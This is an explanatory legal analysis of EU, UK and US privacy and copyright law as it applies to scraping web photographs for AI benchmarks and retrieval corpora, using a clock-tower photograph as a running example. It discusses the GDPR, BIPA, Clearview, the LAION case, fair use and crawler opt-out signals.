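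The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers downloading and storing such data as well as publishing it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has drafted the most detailed official advice on how the GDPR applies to scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) deal with private organisations that scrape to train generative models. The laboratory isn't training a model and may belong to a public body, so the guidelines apply to it only by analogy, but they show how regulators read the relevant articles.

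### Is it personal data, and who is responsible?

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the laboratory or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A neighbour could recognise the woman in the photograph, and a face recognition service might too, so the photograph is personal data even though the laboratory doesn't know who she is. A photograph of a blurred figure in the distance might not be personal data. Hong and colleagues conclude that the faces and résumés in CommonPool are also personal data, and stress that a picture on an open blog remains protected.

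The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a corpus built at a university, that is normally the university, not the student who wrote the download script. A firm hired to scrape on the university's instructions is a processor, and the university is still the controller. Two laboratories that choose the search terms together may be joint controllers.

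A team that downloads the benchmark is responsible for its own use of it. According to the EDPB, whoever scraped the data is not, in principle, responsible for what others do with it. But the laboratory must justify its own decision to publish. Releasing only a table of URLs would not remove the laboratory's duties, since it would still have handled the images while building the benchmark, and the captions might contain names.

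A laboratory in the United States might be outside the GDPR. The law covers organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Hong and colleagues suggest that continuously scraping and analysing European websites could count as monitoring. That is plausible for a company that tracks faces across the web, but much less so for a laboratory that downloads a set of clock-tower pictures once.

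### Why consent rarely works

Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, of which consent is the best known. Valid consent is a free, specific and informed choice, and the person can withdraw it later. The laboratory can't ask the woman for consent because it doesn't know her name. It could try to identify her with a face recognition service, but that would intrude on her far more than the benchmark does.

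The EDPB considers consent "most probably" unavailable for large-scale scraping, for much the same reason. It adds that neither posting something publicly nor failing to block crawlers from a website amounts to consent to scraping. There is even less basis for inferring the woman's consent, because she didn't post the photograph. Consent is more practical when a curator commissions the pictures.

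### The three steps of the legitimate-interests test

Private organisations that scrape usually rely on legitimate interests instead. This basis has three conditions, and a curator has to meet all of them.

A legitimate interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. Testing whether AI systems correctly answer questions about buildings should qualify easily. The EDPB cites developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest.

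The use of personal data also has to be necessary for that interest, meaning that it helps achieve the purpose and no less intrusive method would work equally well. The laboratory needs a picture of the tower, but probably not of this woman. Another photograph may show the tower without anyone recognisable in front of it, and blurring her face would leave the clock visible. There is a stronger case for including people in a benchmark about street markets, though their faces may not need to be recognisable.

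Finally, the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the laboratory's interest, and children's interests get extra weight. The EDPB looks at the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and what they could reasonably expect. People are more likely to expect reuse of something they posted publicly themselves than of something posted by another person or on a site that forbids scraping.

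In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without extra safeguards, fails the test. In another, a company building a text system generally passes if it uses only open sources where people clearly chose to publish, respects copyright holders' objections, limits what the model can reproduce and helps people exercise their rights. The benchmark falls between these examples because a photograph of a woman shopping is much less open to abuse than a library of voices, but she did not choose to publish it.

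If the balance goes against the laboratory, it can add safeguards, such as an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts. The EDPB doesn't count measures the law already requires. On these facts, the laboratory has a reasonable argument for downloading and checking the photograph, but a weak one for publishing her face unaltered, mainly because it could easily avoid doing so.

Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their official tasks, so a public university may need a different legal basis. Public universities often justify research as a task in the public interest, which EU or national law has to establish. They must still show that they need the personal data, and the picture of the tower raises the same difficulty as before.

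### Telling people and collecting less

An organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person it is about must normally tell that person within a month. The notice covers who holds the data, where it came from, what it is for and what rights the person has. The organisation is exempt if telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The EDPB weighs the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not being told, taking into account how many there are, how old the data is and what safeguards exist. In one of its examples, a developer collects posts up to 20 years old, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people, and need not contact them individually. In another, a developer collects two years of recent discussions among 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must write to them. The laboratory's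 position is closer to the first example, except perhaps for pictures whose captions name someone who is easy to contact.

A controller that uses the exception must still publish the information. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of source addresses with collection dates. Such a list would help someone who already suspected that their picture was in the benchmark, but the woman is unlikely to visit the laboratory's website without that suspicion. The laboratory does not have to work out who she is in case she makes a request. If she contacts it and identifies her picture, however, she can exercise her rights over it, including the right to request erasure.

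Data minimisation applies at every stage, but it doesn't rule out large collections. The EDPB advises controllers to define precise collection criteria before they start, consider synthetic data, and leave out sites likely to hold unnecessary sensitive material, such as social networks used mainly by minors. During and after collection, they should filter out data in a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers, and anonymise what they can.

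Hong and colleagues doubt that a developer could justify keeping 136,000 people's résumés to train a general image-caption model. A benchmark of landmark photographs has an even narrower purpose, so keeping any résumé in it is harder to justify. That purpose also makes compliance easier, because the laboratory can specify exactly what a useful picture looks like.

### What the research rules relax

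The GDPR treats scientific research more leniently in several ways:

- It presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the purpose for which someone first collected it.
- Researchers may keep personal data for longer.
- They may refuse erasure if it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- National law may limit some other rights, including access and objection.
- The notice exception mentions research specifically, so researchers can rely on it more readily than companies with other purposes.

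These provisions don't supply a legal basis, and they require safeguards. Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to use data that doesn't identify people if such data can achieve their purpose. If blurred pictures test a retrieval system just as well, the research rules support blurring. The erasure exception also gives the laboratory little help with the woman's picture, because a benchmark of several thousand photographs would still work without it.

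The GDPR requires member states to protect academic expression, along with journalism and art, and to grant exemptions where needed. These exemptions may cover a researcher who reproduces a photograph in an article to criticise a dataset. Whether they cover releasing the dataset itself depends on national law, which varies a good deal between member states.

It is also unclear how much commercial work counts as research. Hong and colleagues think a company training a product probably couldn't use the GDPR's research provision for sensitive data, although an academic might. But the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe research broadly and include privately funded work.

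### When a photograph is biometric or otherwise sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of information, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Using such data is unlawful unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and the use must also have a legal basis.

According to the GDPR's recitals, a photograph of a face is biometric data only when someone processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. Hong and colleagues describe each unblurred face in CommonPool as biometric data, which is too broad as a statement of EU law. A face embedding made for matching people clearly qualifies. A CLIP embedding of a photograph of a whole market square probably doesn't, because its purpose is to find similar scenes. Face detection alone doesn't qualify either, because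 it finds a face without identifying the person.

Grouping faces is a harder case. DeepImageSearch did this to find who reappeared in an album. Under the EDPB's earlier guidelines on video cameras, recognising that the same person has returned counts as unique identification, even if nobody knows their name. On that reading, a curator who groups faces across a corpus needs one of the exceptions.

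A picture can reveal sensitive information without face matching, for example by showing someone in a wheelchair or wearing a religious headscarf. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive if it reveals a protected fact indirectly. Applied strictly to photographs, this ruling would make almost any large collection of street scenes unlawful unless an exception applied.

One possible exception covers information that a person has themselves "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice required the person to have clearly chosen to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. Someone who posts a self-portrait from a Pride march on an open account may well have made that choice. The woman in the square has not, because a tourist took her picture and an editor uploaded it. Even for the self-portrait, the exception removes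 only the extra prohibition, so the curator still needs a legal basis. Hong and colleagues add that people may publish something for a particular audience without accepting every later use.

The EDPB offers a limited way through for sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident. It draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A controller can use this reasoning only if all of these conditions hold:

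- its activity is relevantly similar to a search engine's;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally;
- it can't easily tell in advance what it will collect;
- it takes measures to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

The measures include filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data as soon as anyone finds it, and checking the system's output. A retrieval corpus works like a search engine, so in that respect the argument may suit it better than it suits a training dataset. The third condition is more of a problem for a small benchmark, because a laboratory with 5,000 pictures can look at them all. Publishing them unchecked would also be hard to reconcile with the fourth condition.

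### State law in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and state privacy laws differ on public information. California and Oregon exclude "publicly available" information from their definitions of personal data. Information covered by the exclusion is exempt from the ordinary duties about notice, deletion and consent.

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $25 million, so it would not apply to the laboratory. It could apply to a company that used the benchmark. Oregon's law has no revenue threshold and has covered many nonprofits since 2025, generally if they handle the data of at least 100,000 Oregon residents. A few thousand landmark photographs would include far fewer people than that.

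The exclusions have limits for organisations subject to these laws. California's exclusion covers government records, widely distributed media and information that the business reasonably believes the person made public. It doesn't cover material that someone shared only with a restricted audience, or biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge. Oregon's exclusion uses a similar test of reasonable belief. The woman didn't publish her picture, so a company would probably have to argue that a travel blog is widely distributed media.

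Hong and colleagues argue that a mass scrape can't satisfy the reasonable-belief test, because a program that copies billions of items can't determine who posted each one or for whom. They also argue that embeddings and labels added by a curator are not "publicly available" in origin, even if the picture is. If courts agreed, a company could use a public photograph freely but still owe duties over the photograph's entry in the index.

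Their strongest claims are open to question. They conclude that CommonPool as a whole doesn't qualify as publicly available, but accept that some items, such as pictures from news sites, could. The second position seems sounder because the laws define categories of information, not of datasets. They also write that Oregon requires consent to use any child's data, whatever its source. But they also say that information meeting Oregon's exclusion isn't personal data, so it is hard to see how the consent rule could apply to it.

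Hong and colleagues want state attorneys general to enforce the existing limits and legislatures to tighten them. Under their proposed wording, scraped data would lose the exclusion unless the controller could show that the person had published it without restriction, that the person knowingly intended to allow unrestricted reuse, and that the platform's terms clearly authorised scraping. A photograph of a passer-by could never meet the first two conditions.

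The opposing view is that broad exclusions protect research and free speech. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000) that a right to control information about yourself is largely a right to stop other people from speaking about you. He accepted that people can bind themselves by contract, but feared that wider restrictions would become a precedent for suppressing other speech. Jane Bambauer, in *Is Data Speech?* (2014), extended the argument to collecting data, arguing that a government that can stop people from gathering facts can stop them from learning and reporting them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated creating and sharing information as speech.

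The proposal by Hong and colleagues shows why this worries researchers. A team studying whether housing advertisements exclude some ethnic groups would have to scrape pictures of people who never considered such a study. It would also need permission from the advertising platform, which could refuse because it fears what the team might find. A narrower rule could exempt research or restrict only certain uses, such as identifying people. The speech argument is weaker for a corpus than for an article, because an operator can usually answer questions about, say, a clock tower without keeping images of strangers' faces.

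Illinois takes that narrower approach. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private entities to give written notice and get a signed release before they collect certain identifiers, including scans of face geometry. The Act excludes photographs, but several courts have allowed claims over face scans that companies made from them. The clock-tower picture is therefore outside the Act until somebody computes a template of the woman's face.

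Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation. An operator that negligently made face templates of 500 Illinois residents could still owe $500,000. The Act doesn't cover government bodies. It also exempts financial institutions, and courts have dismissed several cases against private universities on that basis, because a university that handles student loans can count as one.

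In 2019, IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a research dataset with measurements of about a million faces from Flickr photographs. Some of the Illinois residents pictured sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it. A federal court ruled for the two companies in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

### Face recognition databases and the Clearview cases

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. The ban covers selling such systems, supplying them for this purpose and using them. Scraping is untargeted when it gathers whatever faces turn up instead of looking for particular people.

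An ordinary retrieval corpus usually falls outside the ban because it isn't a face recognition database. The laboratory collects pictures of towers, and its index compares whole scenes. However, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban also covers a database with other purposes if people can use it for face recognition. An operator who crawled the web, stored a separate embedding for each face and let users search with a snapshot would run a serious risk of breaking the law, even if the product's name mentioned only landmarks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes changes approved in June 2026 as simplifying compliance while keeping the Act's main provisions.

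Clearview AI, which built its face recognition system from web photographs, is the main example of enforcement. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They found that it had no legal basis for collecting faces and turning them into searchable templates. France's regulator, the CNIL, rejected legitimate interests as a legal basis because the collection was so intrusive and extensive, and because people who post photographs don't expect a company to use them in a system for the police.

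These decisions establish that a photograph being public is not a legal basis for processing it, and that European regulators will act against a company with no office in the EU. Making Clearview comply has been harder. The CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had obeyed the first order.

In Britain, the dispute over Clearview has been about jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

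In 2022, Clearview settled a case under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act by agreeing not to give most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its face database. Federal law did not impose such a restriction.

The Clearview decisions are weak precedents against the laboratory because Clearview collected faces to identify people, whereas the woman is in the benchmark by accident. The cases would be much more relevant if the laboratory added face search.

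### Guidance and reform by December 2026

European regulators have not banned scraping for AI, but they expect curators to justify and limit it. The EDPB adopted its guidelines in draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, so the final text may differ. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on a legal blog, praises the EDPB for acknowledging that controllers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but argues that the requirements don't always reflect those limits. These limits are less of a problem for retrieval, since an operator can inspect and delete entries.

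The CNIL's June 2025 advice on scraping accepts legitimate interests as a possible legal basis if developers define what they collect in advance, promptly delete irrelevant personal data and avoid sites that clearly object. It also suggests excluding especially intrusive sources, such as health forums, by default. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) notes that the CNIL issued further guidance on AI agents in July 2026. Agents are relevant here because they can collect pictures while answering a question.

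In December 2024, the ICO said it regards legitimate interests as the only realistic legal basis for training generative AI on scraped data. It expects developers to explain why they could not get the data another way, for example under licence from publishers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since amended British law to confirm that scientific research can be commercial, which could bring some company benchmarks within the British research rules.

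All three regulators write mainly about model training. Curators of retrieval corpora can use most of the advice on collection, but the regulators say little about later decisions, such as how long to keep a photograph or which queries should return it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under one amendment, data would not necessarily count as personal for one organisation just because another could use it to identify someone. Under that rule, the laboratory might have argued that it was not holding personal data when it held the clock-tower photograph, because it had no realistic way of naming the woman.

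The EU's member governments rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

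The governments have been less consistent about training AI on personal data. In April they opposed a new article that would allow it on the basis of legitimate interests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their October position clarifies the legal ground for such training and would allow some use of sensitive data with safeguards. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Tomas Rudl of the German news site netzpolitik.org sees this as opening personal data to AI companies at the expense of privacy. The effect on retrieval is uncertain, because searching stored photographs is not the same as training on them.

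The research proposals matter more to the laboratory. Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that the Commission wanted to define scientific research, recognise it as a legitimate interest and relax the duty to inform people. A paper by the EU Council presidency suggested defining research by principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest, ethical standards and verifiable results. A university benchmark could probably meet that definition, but a company that kept its corpus and results secret would find it harder.

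None of this is law yet. Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament agrees on its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that the Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. A curator working in December 2026 therefore has to follow the existing GDPR.

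### Research-ethics boards

Universities also have ethics boards that review research on people. In the United States, the main federal rules, known as the Common Rule, define a human subject as a living person with whom a researcher interacts, or about whom the researcher obtains or uses identifiable *private* information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or that it would not become public.

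A board applying this definition to the clock-tower photograph will probably decide that no human subject is involved. The team never met the woman, she was in a public square, and her picture was already online. Even if the information counted as private, the rules exempt secondary research on identifiable material that is publicly available. Many scraped datasets may therefore never receive a full review, and a researcher can truthfully report that the board required none.

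There are good reasons for such a limit. Boards developed largely in response to abusive medical experiments, and they lack both the time and the expertise to examine every web photograph. Historians and media scholars would rightly object if they needed approval to study old newspapers.

Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argue in *Where Are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?* (2016) that the rules wrongly assume public data carries little risk. The danger often comes from combining and reusing data, which a test based on the data's source will miss. This argument is closely related to contextual integrity. The Common Rule also tells boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. A board could therefore conclude that the laboratory's study harms nobody without asking how other people might use the published pictures.

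A review board's approval doesn't guarantee that a dataset is safe to release. Michael Zimmer's *"But the Data Is Already Public"* (2010) examines a set of Facebook profiles of students at an unnamed American college, which researchers released after their board had approved the project. Zimmer and others soon worked out that the college was Harvard, which made individual students much easier to identify.

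European reviewers are more likely to ask about scraped photographs because EU research funding requires applicants to declare their use of personal data, including data from public sources. An ethics board's approval does not provide a legal basis for processing the data under the GDPR.

The American rules depend heavily on how researchers obtain a picture, as a case at Duke University shows. In 2016 a team there released video of more than 2,700 people walking across campus, to help others develop systems for tracking people between cameras. Because the team recorded people itself, it needed the ethics board's approval. The university later found that the team had broken the terms of that approval by filming outdoors and by releasing the data without restrictions, and the team took the dataset down in 2019. If the team had downloaded similar footage from a public website, it might not have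 needed the board's approval.

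## Copyright licences, search-engine terms and crawling signals

A photographer's copyright licence does not mean that the person pictured has consented. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, which many photographers use to let others copy their work, expressly leaves out publicity, privacy and similar personality rights. The person granting the licence only agrees not to use their own rights of this kind to block the permitted uses. Someone who licenses a self-portrait therefore gives up some control over their own image, but a photographer can't waive the rights of other people in the picture.

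IBM's *Diversity in Faces* used Flickr photographs that had Creative Commons licences. When news reports revealed this in 2019, Ryan Merkley, then chief executive of Creative Commons, responded that copyright is not a good tool for protecting individual privacy or dealing with research ethics in AI.

In 2007, Virgin Mobile Australia used a Flickr photograph of Alison Chang, a Texas teenager, in an advertising campaign. Her church youth counsellor had taken the picture and chosen a licence that allowed commercial use, but Chang had never agreed to appear in an advertisement. Her family sued, and a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in 2009 because it had no jurisdiction over the Australian company, without deciding whether Virgin had needed her consent.

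### Four layers of permission

A curator who finds the clock-tower photograph through an image search deals with four sets of permissions.

| Layer | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the photograph | The photographer, or whoever has acquired the rights | Copying, altering and sharing the picture |
| Website terms | The company that runs the site | Automated access to the site |
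| Search terms | The search company | Automated searching and storing the results |
| Dataset licence | The curator | Whatever the curator made, such as labels or a table of addresses |

Permission under a copyright licence, a search engine's terms or a site's crawling signals doesn't carry over to the others. A tourist might let anyone copy a picture on a blog whose host forbids bots. If a picture has no licence, copyright law reserves the rights by default, and a curator needs either permission or a legal exception.

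CommonPool's curators released the dataset under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. Hong and colleagues explain that the licence covers the table of web addresses and captions, not the images. People often misread this licence, and someone who saw only the label could easily conclude that 12.8 billion photographs were free to reuse. The curators wrote that they intended CommonPool for academic research, but the licence doesn't prohibit commercial use of the table, and some people posting on the project's page mentioned downloading it for a company.

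Ren and colleagues are more careful with MemLens, their memory test. They license their own questions and annotations under CC BY 4.0 and their code under the MIT licence, and state that the third-party images keep the licences of their source sites. They say they redistribute the images only so that others can reproduce the tests. Their account of who owns what is accurate, but it doesn't give them permission to redistribute a picture whose owner never offered a licence. They also don't list a licence among the information recorded for each image, so a user has to visit thousands of pages to find the terms.

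The watermark filter should reduce the number of agency photographs, but unmarked photographs have the same copyright protection, and amateurs rarely add watermarks.

The terms of a valid Creative Commons licence can conflict with privacy. Most of these licences require credit, so a curator has to keep the creator's name if the creator supplied one. For a self-portrait, this means storing a face and a name together, although the licensor can ask for the credit to be removed. Licences with a "NoDerivatives" condition forbid sharing altered versions, so a curator who blurs someone's face to protect their privacy and publishes the result might breach the licence.

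### What a licence filter guarantees

Google Images has a filter for pictures with Creative Commons licences, and Bing has a similar one. Google's filter uses licence information that websites attach to their images, and Google tells users to check that a licence is legitimate before they rely on it.

A picture passes a search engine's licence filter when somebody has labelled it as licensed, but that person may not own it. If a blogger copies an agency photograph and puts a CC BY label on the whole site, the agency's picture can appear in the filtered results. Users also have to check the licence conditions themselves, since a picture in the results may not be available for commercial use.

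Filtering is still useful because it gives a curator a specific claim to check and a record to keep. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so if a photographer later withdraws the label, anyone who already has the picture may keep using it under the old terms. A curator who saved the licence and the date can prove that those terms applied when the picture was collected.

No search filter selects pictures by whether the people in them gave permission. The closest thing is a warning about personality rights that volunteers add to some pictures of identifiable people on Wikimedia Commons, a library of freely licensed media. A curator collecting from Commons could use the warning to find pictures that need a closer look.

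### Search companies are closing their interfaces

Search companies have long restricted what customers may do with results. Microsoft's Bing search interface let programs request results, but its terms generally forbade storing them. The terms also prohibited using the results to train or evaluate machine-learning systems, which seems to rule out building a benchmark. Google's general terms for its programming interfaces forbid building databases or making permanent copies of the content unless the content's owner or the law allows it.

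Both companies have since reduced access. Microsoft shut down the Bing interface in August 2025 and directed customers to a service that feeds search results to an AI model without giving developers the raw content. Google no longer accepts new customers for its Custom Search interface, which Ma and colleagues used to find web pages for their test, and has given existing customers until 1 January 2027 to move elsewhere.

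A curator can instead run a script that reads the ordinary results page. This avoids the developer terms, but Google's general terms of service still apply. They forbid automated access that violates the machine-readable instructions on Google's sites, and those instructions disallow crawling of its search results.

Other curators pay a company to do the scraping. One such company, SerpApi, sells Google results in a form that programs can read. Google sued it in December 2025 under the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Google alleges that SerpApi disguised its automated requests to defeat SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots, and resold material that Google licenses from others, including images. SerpApi says it supplies information anyone can see in a browser without signing in. If Google is right, the seller would have broken the law to obtain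 the results that curators buy, whatever the licence on each photograph.

Search-engine terms that restrict bulk collection give the people pictured some protection, but they exist to protect the search companies' business, and the people pictured can't enforce them. They also push researchers towards less accountable suppliers or towards live search, which is harder to audit.

Websites' own terms can also be hard to enforce. In January 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so a court could rule differently on another site's terms.

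### Text and data mining in the EU

Without a licence, a curator in the EU can turn to two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns and correlations. Both come from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market:

- Article 3 covers research organisations working for scientific research. Copyright owners can't opt out, and a contract can't override it.
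- Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation has to be machine-readable.

Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. A university laboratory that downloads the clock-tower photograph and uses software to check whether it matches its caption has a good case for relying on Article 3. Publishing the photograph in a benchmark is much harder to justify, because the exception covers copying and analysis. Germany's version lets researchers share copies with a defined group of collaborators and with individual reviewers, but only until the collaboration or review ends.

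German courts treat making a photograph available online as a separate act that needs its own permission. In September 2026 the Hamburg regional court upheld a photographer's claims for an injunction and damages over a picture on Pinterest. Albrecht (2026) reports in *LG Hamburg* that even re-pinning a photograph without permission can infringe the photographer's rights. If that applies to a personal Pinterest board, a public benchmark containing thousands of photographs is unlikely to carry less legal risk.

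### The LAION case

In the leading case on image datasets, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a stock photograph that it had copied in the second half of 2021 while building LAION-5B. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces the court's press release in English, LAION took image addresses from an existing American dataset, downloaded the pictures, and used software to check whether each matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and published the addresses and descriptions of the rest.

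Releasing only links didn't avoid the copyright question, because LAION had to copy the pictures to choose the links. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* lists LAION's three defences: the copy was temporary, it was text and data mining, or the photographer had implicitly consented.

The Hamburg regional court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under the research exception, and the higher regional court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges accepted that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that both mining exceptions covered the copying. They regarded comparing an image with its description as itself a form of analysis, so they did not have to decide whether training a model also qualifies.

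Kneschke relied on a notice on the stock agency's website. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* quotes the notice, which bans "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose, including scraping. The judges let him rely on the agency's notice because he sold his pictures through the agency. But the notice was in ordinary English, and he had not shown that software could read such a reservation in 2021. heise online's *AI Training* calls this one of the two most important points.

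The date of the scraping could be decisive in later cases. Software that couldn't interpret a page of legal terms in 2021 can do it easily now, and the regional court suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might count as machine-readable. A curator who scraped the same site in December 2026 would have a weaker defence than LAION had.

The higher court accepted that LAION pursues non-commercial purposes even though companies can use its dataset, because publishing openly includes making the data available to everyone. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes the research exception as broad and unrestricted. Rightsholders cannot opt out of that exception, so Kneschke can win only if neither it nor the general exception applies.

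Freelens, a German photographers' association, has published an argument that treating AI training as data mining reverses how copyright works. Protection normally begins when someone creates a work, but under an opt-out system the creator has to object in the correct technical form, which many self-employed people can't manage. The strongest counterargument is that nobody could negotiate with the owners of 5.85 billion images. This doesn't apply to a curator who needs 5,000 photographs, since a small team could choose licensed ones.

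Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the Laion case on 3 September 2026. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the court was poised to send questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court's decision is due on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026), and may well refer questions to the EU court instead of giving a final judgment.

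### Training and retrieval

In a case over song lyrics, the Munich regional court held that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers copying works to assemble training material, but not the training itself (LG München I, 2025). Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thinks the exception usually covers training too.

Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 is more important for its treatment of retrieval. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had sued Google over the use of its news articles in Gemini, which looks up current web pages and builds answers from them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that Szpunar considers this an online use of the articles, so publishers' rights apply. But those rights protect the wording, not the news. He sees a relevant copy in two situations:

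- the system gets the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or a barrier against scraping;
- the answer recognisably takes over so much of the wording that nobody needs to read the original.

The chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it fails to take the precautions expected of a careful operator.

The opinion doesn't bind the court, which often follows such opinions but has not set a date for its judgment. It also concerns the special rights of press publishers, not photographs on travel blogs. By analogy, it could still cause problems for systems that display images, because showing a photograph reproduces the photographer's work, whereas news can be reported in new words. A system that used the clock-tower picture to work out the tower's age and replied only in text would be in a better legal position, and it would also keep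 the woman's face out of the answer.

### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has a flexible exception called fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the work's market.

The cases closest to image retrieval are about thumbnails. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a search engine's thumbnails of a photographer's pictures were fair use because they helped people find pictures and were too small to replace the originals. The search engine had copied the full-size pictures to make the thumbnails, then deleted those copies. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the same court reached a similar conclusion about Google's thumbnails. It also held that Google did not itself display the full-size pictures when a user's browser loaded them from other websites, although some courts elsewhere have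 rejected that reasoning.

In 2010, Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached much the same result on different grounds, holding that an artist who puts pictures online without blocking search engines implicitly consents to thumbnails in their results. LAION makes a similar argument about implied consent, but consent to appear in a search engine that sends visitors to your website is very different from consent to appear in a dataset that doesn't.

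These precedents help a retrieval system that stores small previews and links to the source. They help much less if it keeps full-size copies and shows them in place of the original pages. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office similarly judged retrieval less likely to be fair use when the system summarises the retrieved works than when it provides links. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss news publishers' claims over summaries by the AI company Cohere, whose system retrieves articles.

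In June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. A curator can't assume these rulings cover retrieval, because the judges assessed what a model learned from books, not a system designed to return them.

A win on copyright would not resolve a bystander's privacy concerns, because courts don't weigh those concerns when they decide whether copying harmed the photographer.

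### How websites tell crawlers to stay away

A website can signal its wishes to crawlers in a file called robots.txt, stored at a standard address on the site. Its rules name a crawler and list the parts of the site it should avoid:

```
User-agent: ExampleAIBot
Disallow: /
```

These lines are a request for a crawler called ExampleAIBot to stay away from the whole site. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and follows it, but compliance is voluntary. The 2022 standard for the format notes that its rules are not a form of access control.

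Robots.txt has some legal weight in the EU. Szpunar names it as a normal way to opt out of data mining, along with Google-Extended, a label that sites can use in the file to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. He also thinks a reservation of rights in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. A curator who relies on the Article 4 exception for data mining but ignores robots.txt therefore risks losing that exception.

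The X-Robots-Tag is an HTTP header that a server can send with an individual file, such as an image. Its values include "noindex", a request for search engines to leave the file out, and "noai", which the art site DeviantArt introduced in 2022 to object to AI training. Sites can also put "noai" in a web page's code, but a program that requests the image directly doesn't read the page.

Compliance varies even among crawlers built in good faith. Common Crawl, the archive behind CommonPool, follows robots.txt, but the snapshots used for CommonPool date from 2014 to 2022, and Hong and colleagues note that many sites added restrictions on AI only from 2023. CommonPool's download tool ignores robots.txt, for practical reasons according to one of its developers. It respects the X-Robots-Tag by default, but users can switch that off. A site owner who objects to AI scraping would therefore have to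 tag every image as well as update robots.txt.

The tool also requests the whole image before acting on the tag, so a site that wants to avoid the load of serving crawlers still bears most of it. People have downloaded DataComp's datasets, including CommonPool, more than two million times.

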